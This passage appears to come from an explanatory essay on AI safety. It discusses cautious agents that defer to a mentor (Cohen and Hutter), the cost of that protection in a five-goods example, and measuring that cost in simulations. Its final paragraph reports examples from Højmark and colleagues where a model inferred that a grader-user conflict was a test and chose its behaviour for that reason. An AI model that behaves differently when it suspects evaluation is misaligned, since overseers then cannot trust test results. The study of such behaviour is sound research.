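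The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe the event, so it could protect the fifth good. If the mentor has never let that good run out, running out is an unprecedented event. But the guarantee can require extreme caution. If $w$ and $c_E$ are both 1%, limiting the risk to 1% takes a $\beta$ of 99.9999%. The guarantee also limits the chance of beneficial unprecedented events, such as a first cure for a disease.

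The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list. This is a mild assumption if the list is long enough, for example if it includes every model that a computer can simulate, but then the agent can't do its calculations in practice. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they don't bound how long this takes.

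### Measuring the sacrifice

In a linear program, designers can use the solver to calculate how much nominal value they lose at each level of protection. Researchers can do something similar for AI systems in simulations, where they know the true reward. Such simulations are the best support for the premise that designers can measure this loss, and they allowed Liu and colleagues to compare their policies on the true reward.

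Outside such tests, the designer can measure the sacrifice only by the stated objective, which may be wrong. In the example with five goods, giving the fifth good 1 unit lowers the stated objective from 3.67 to 3.24, an apparent loss of 11%, but raises the true value from minus infinity to 3.24. A designer who relied on the stated objective would see only the loss and might remove the protection.

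Testing the system's behavior can reveal some of the benefit, but the benefit is harder to measure if training has taught the system to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples where a model concluded that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test, and sided with the user for that reason. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of what the system will do when nobody is grading it.
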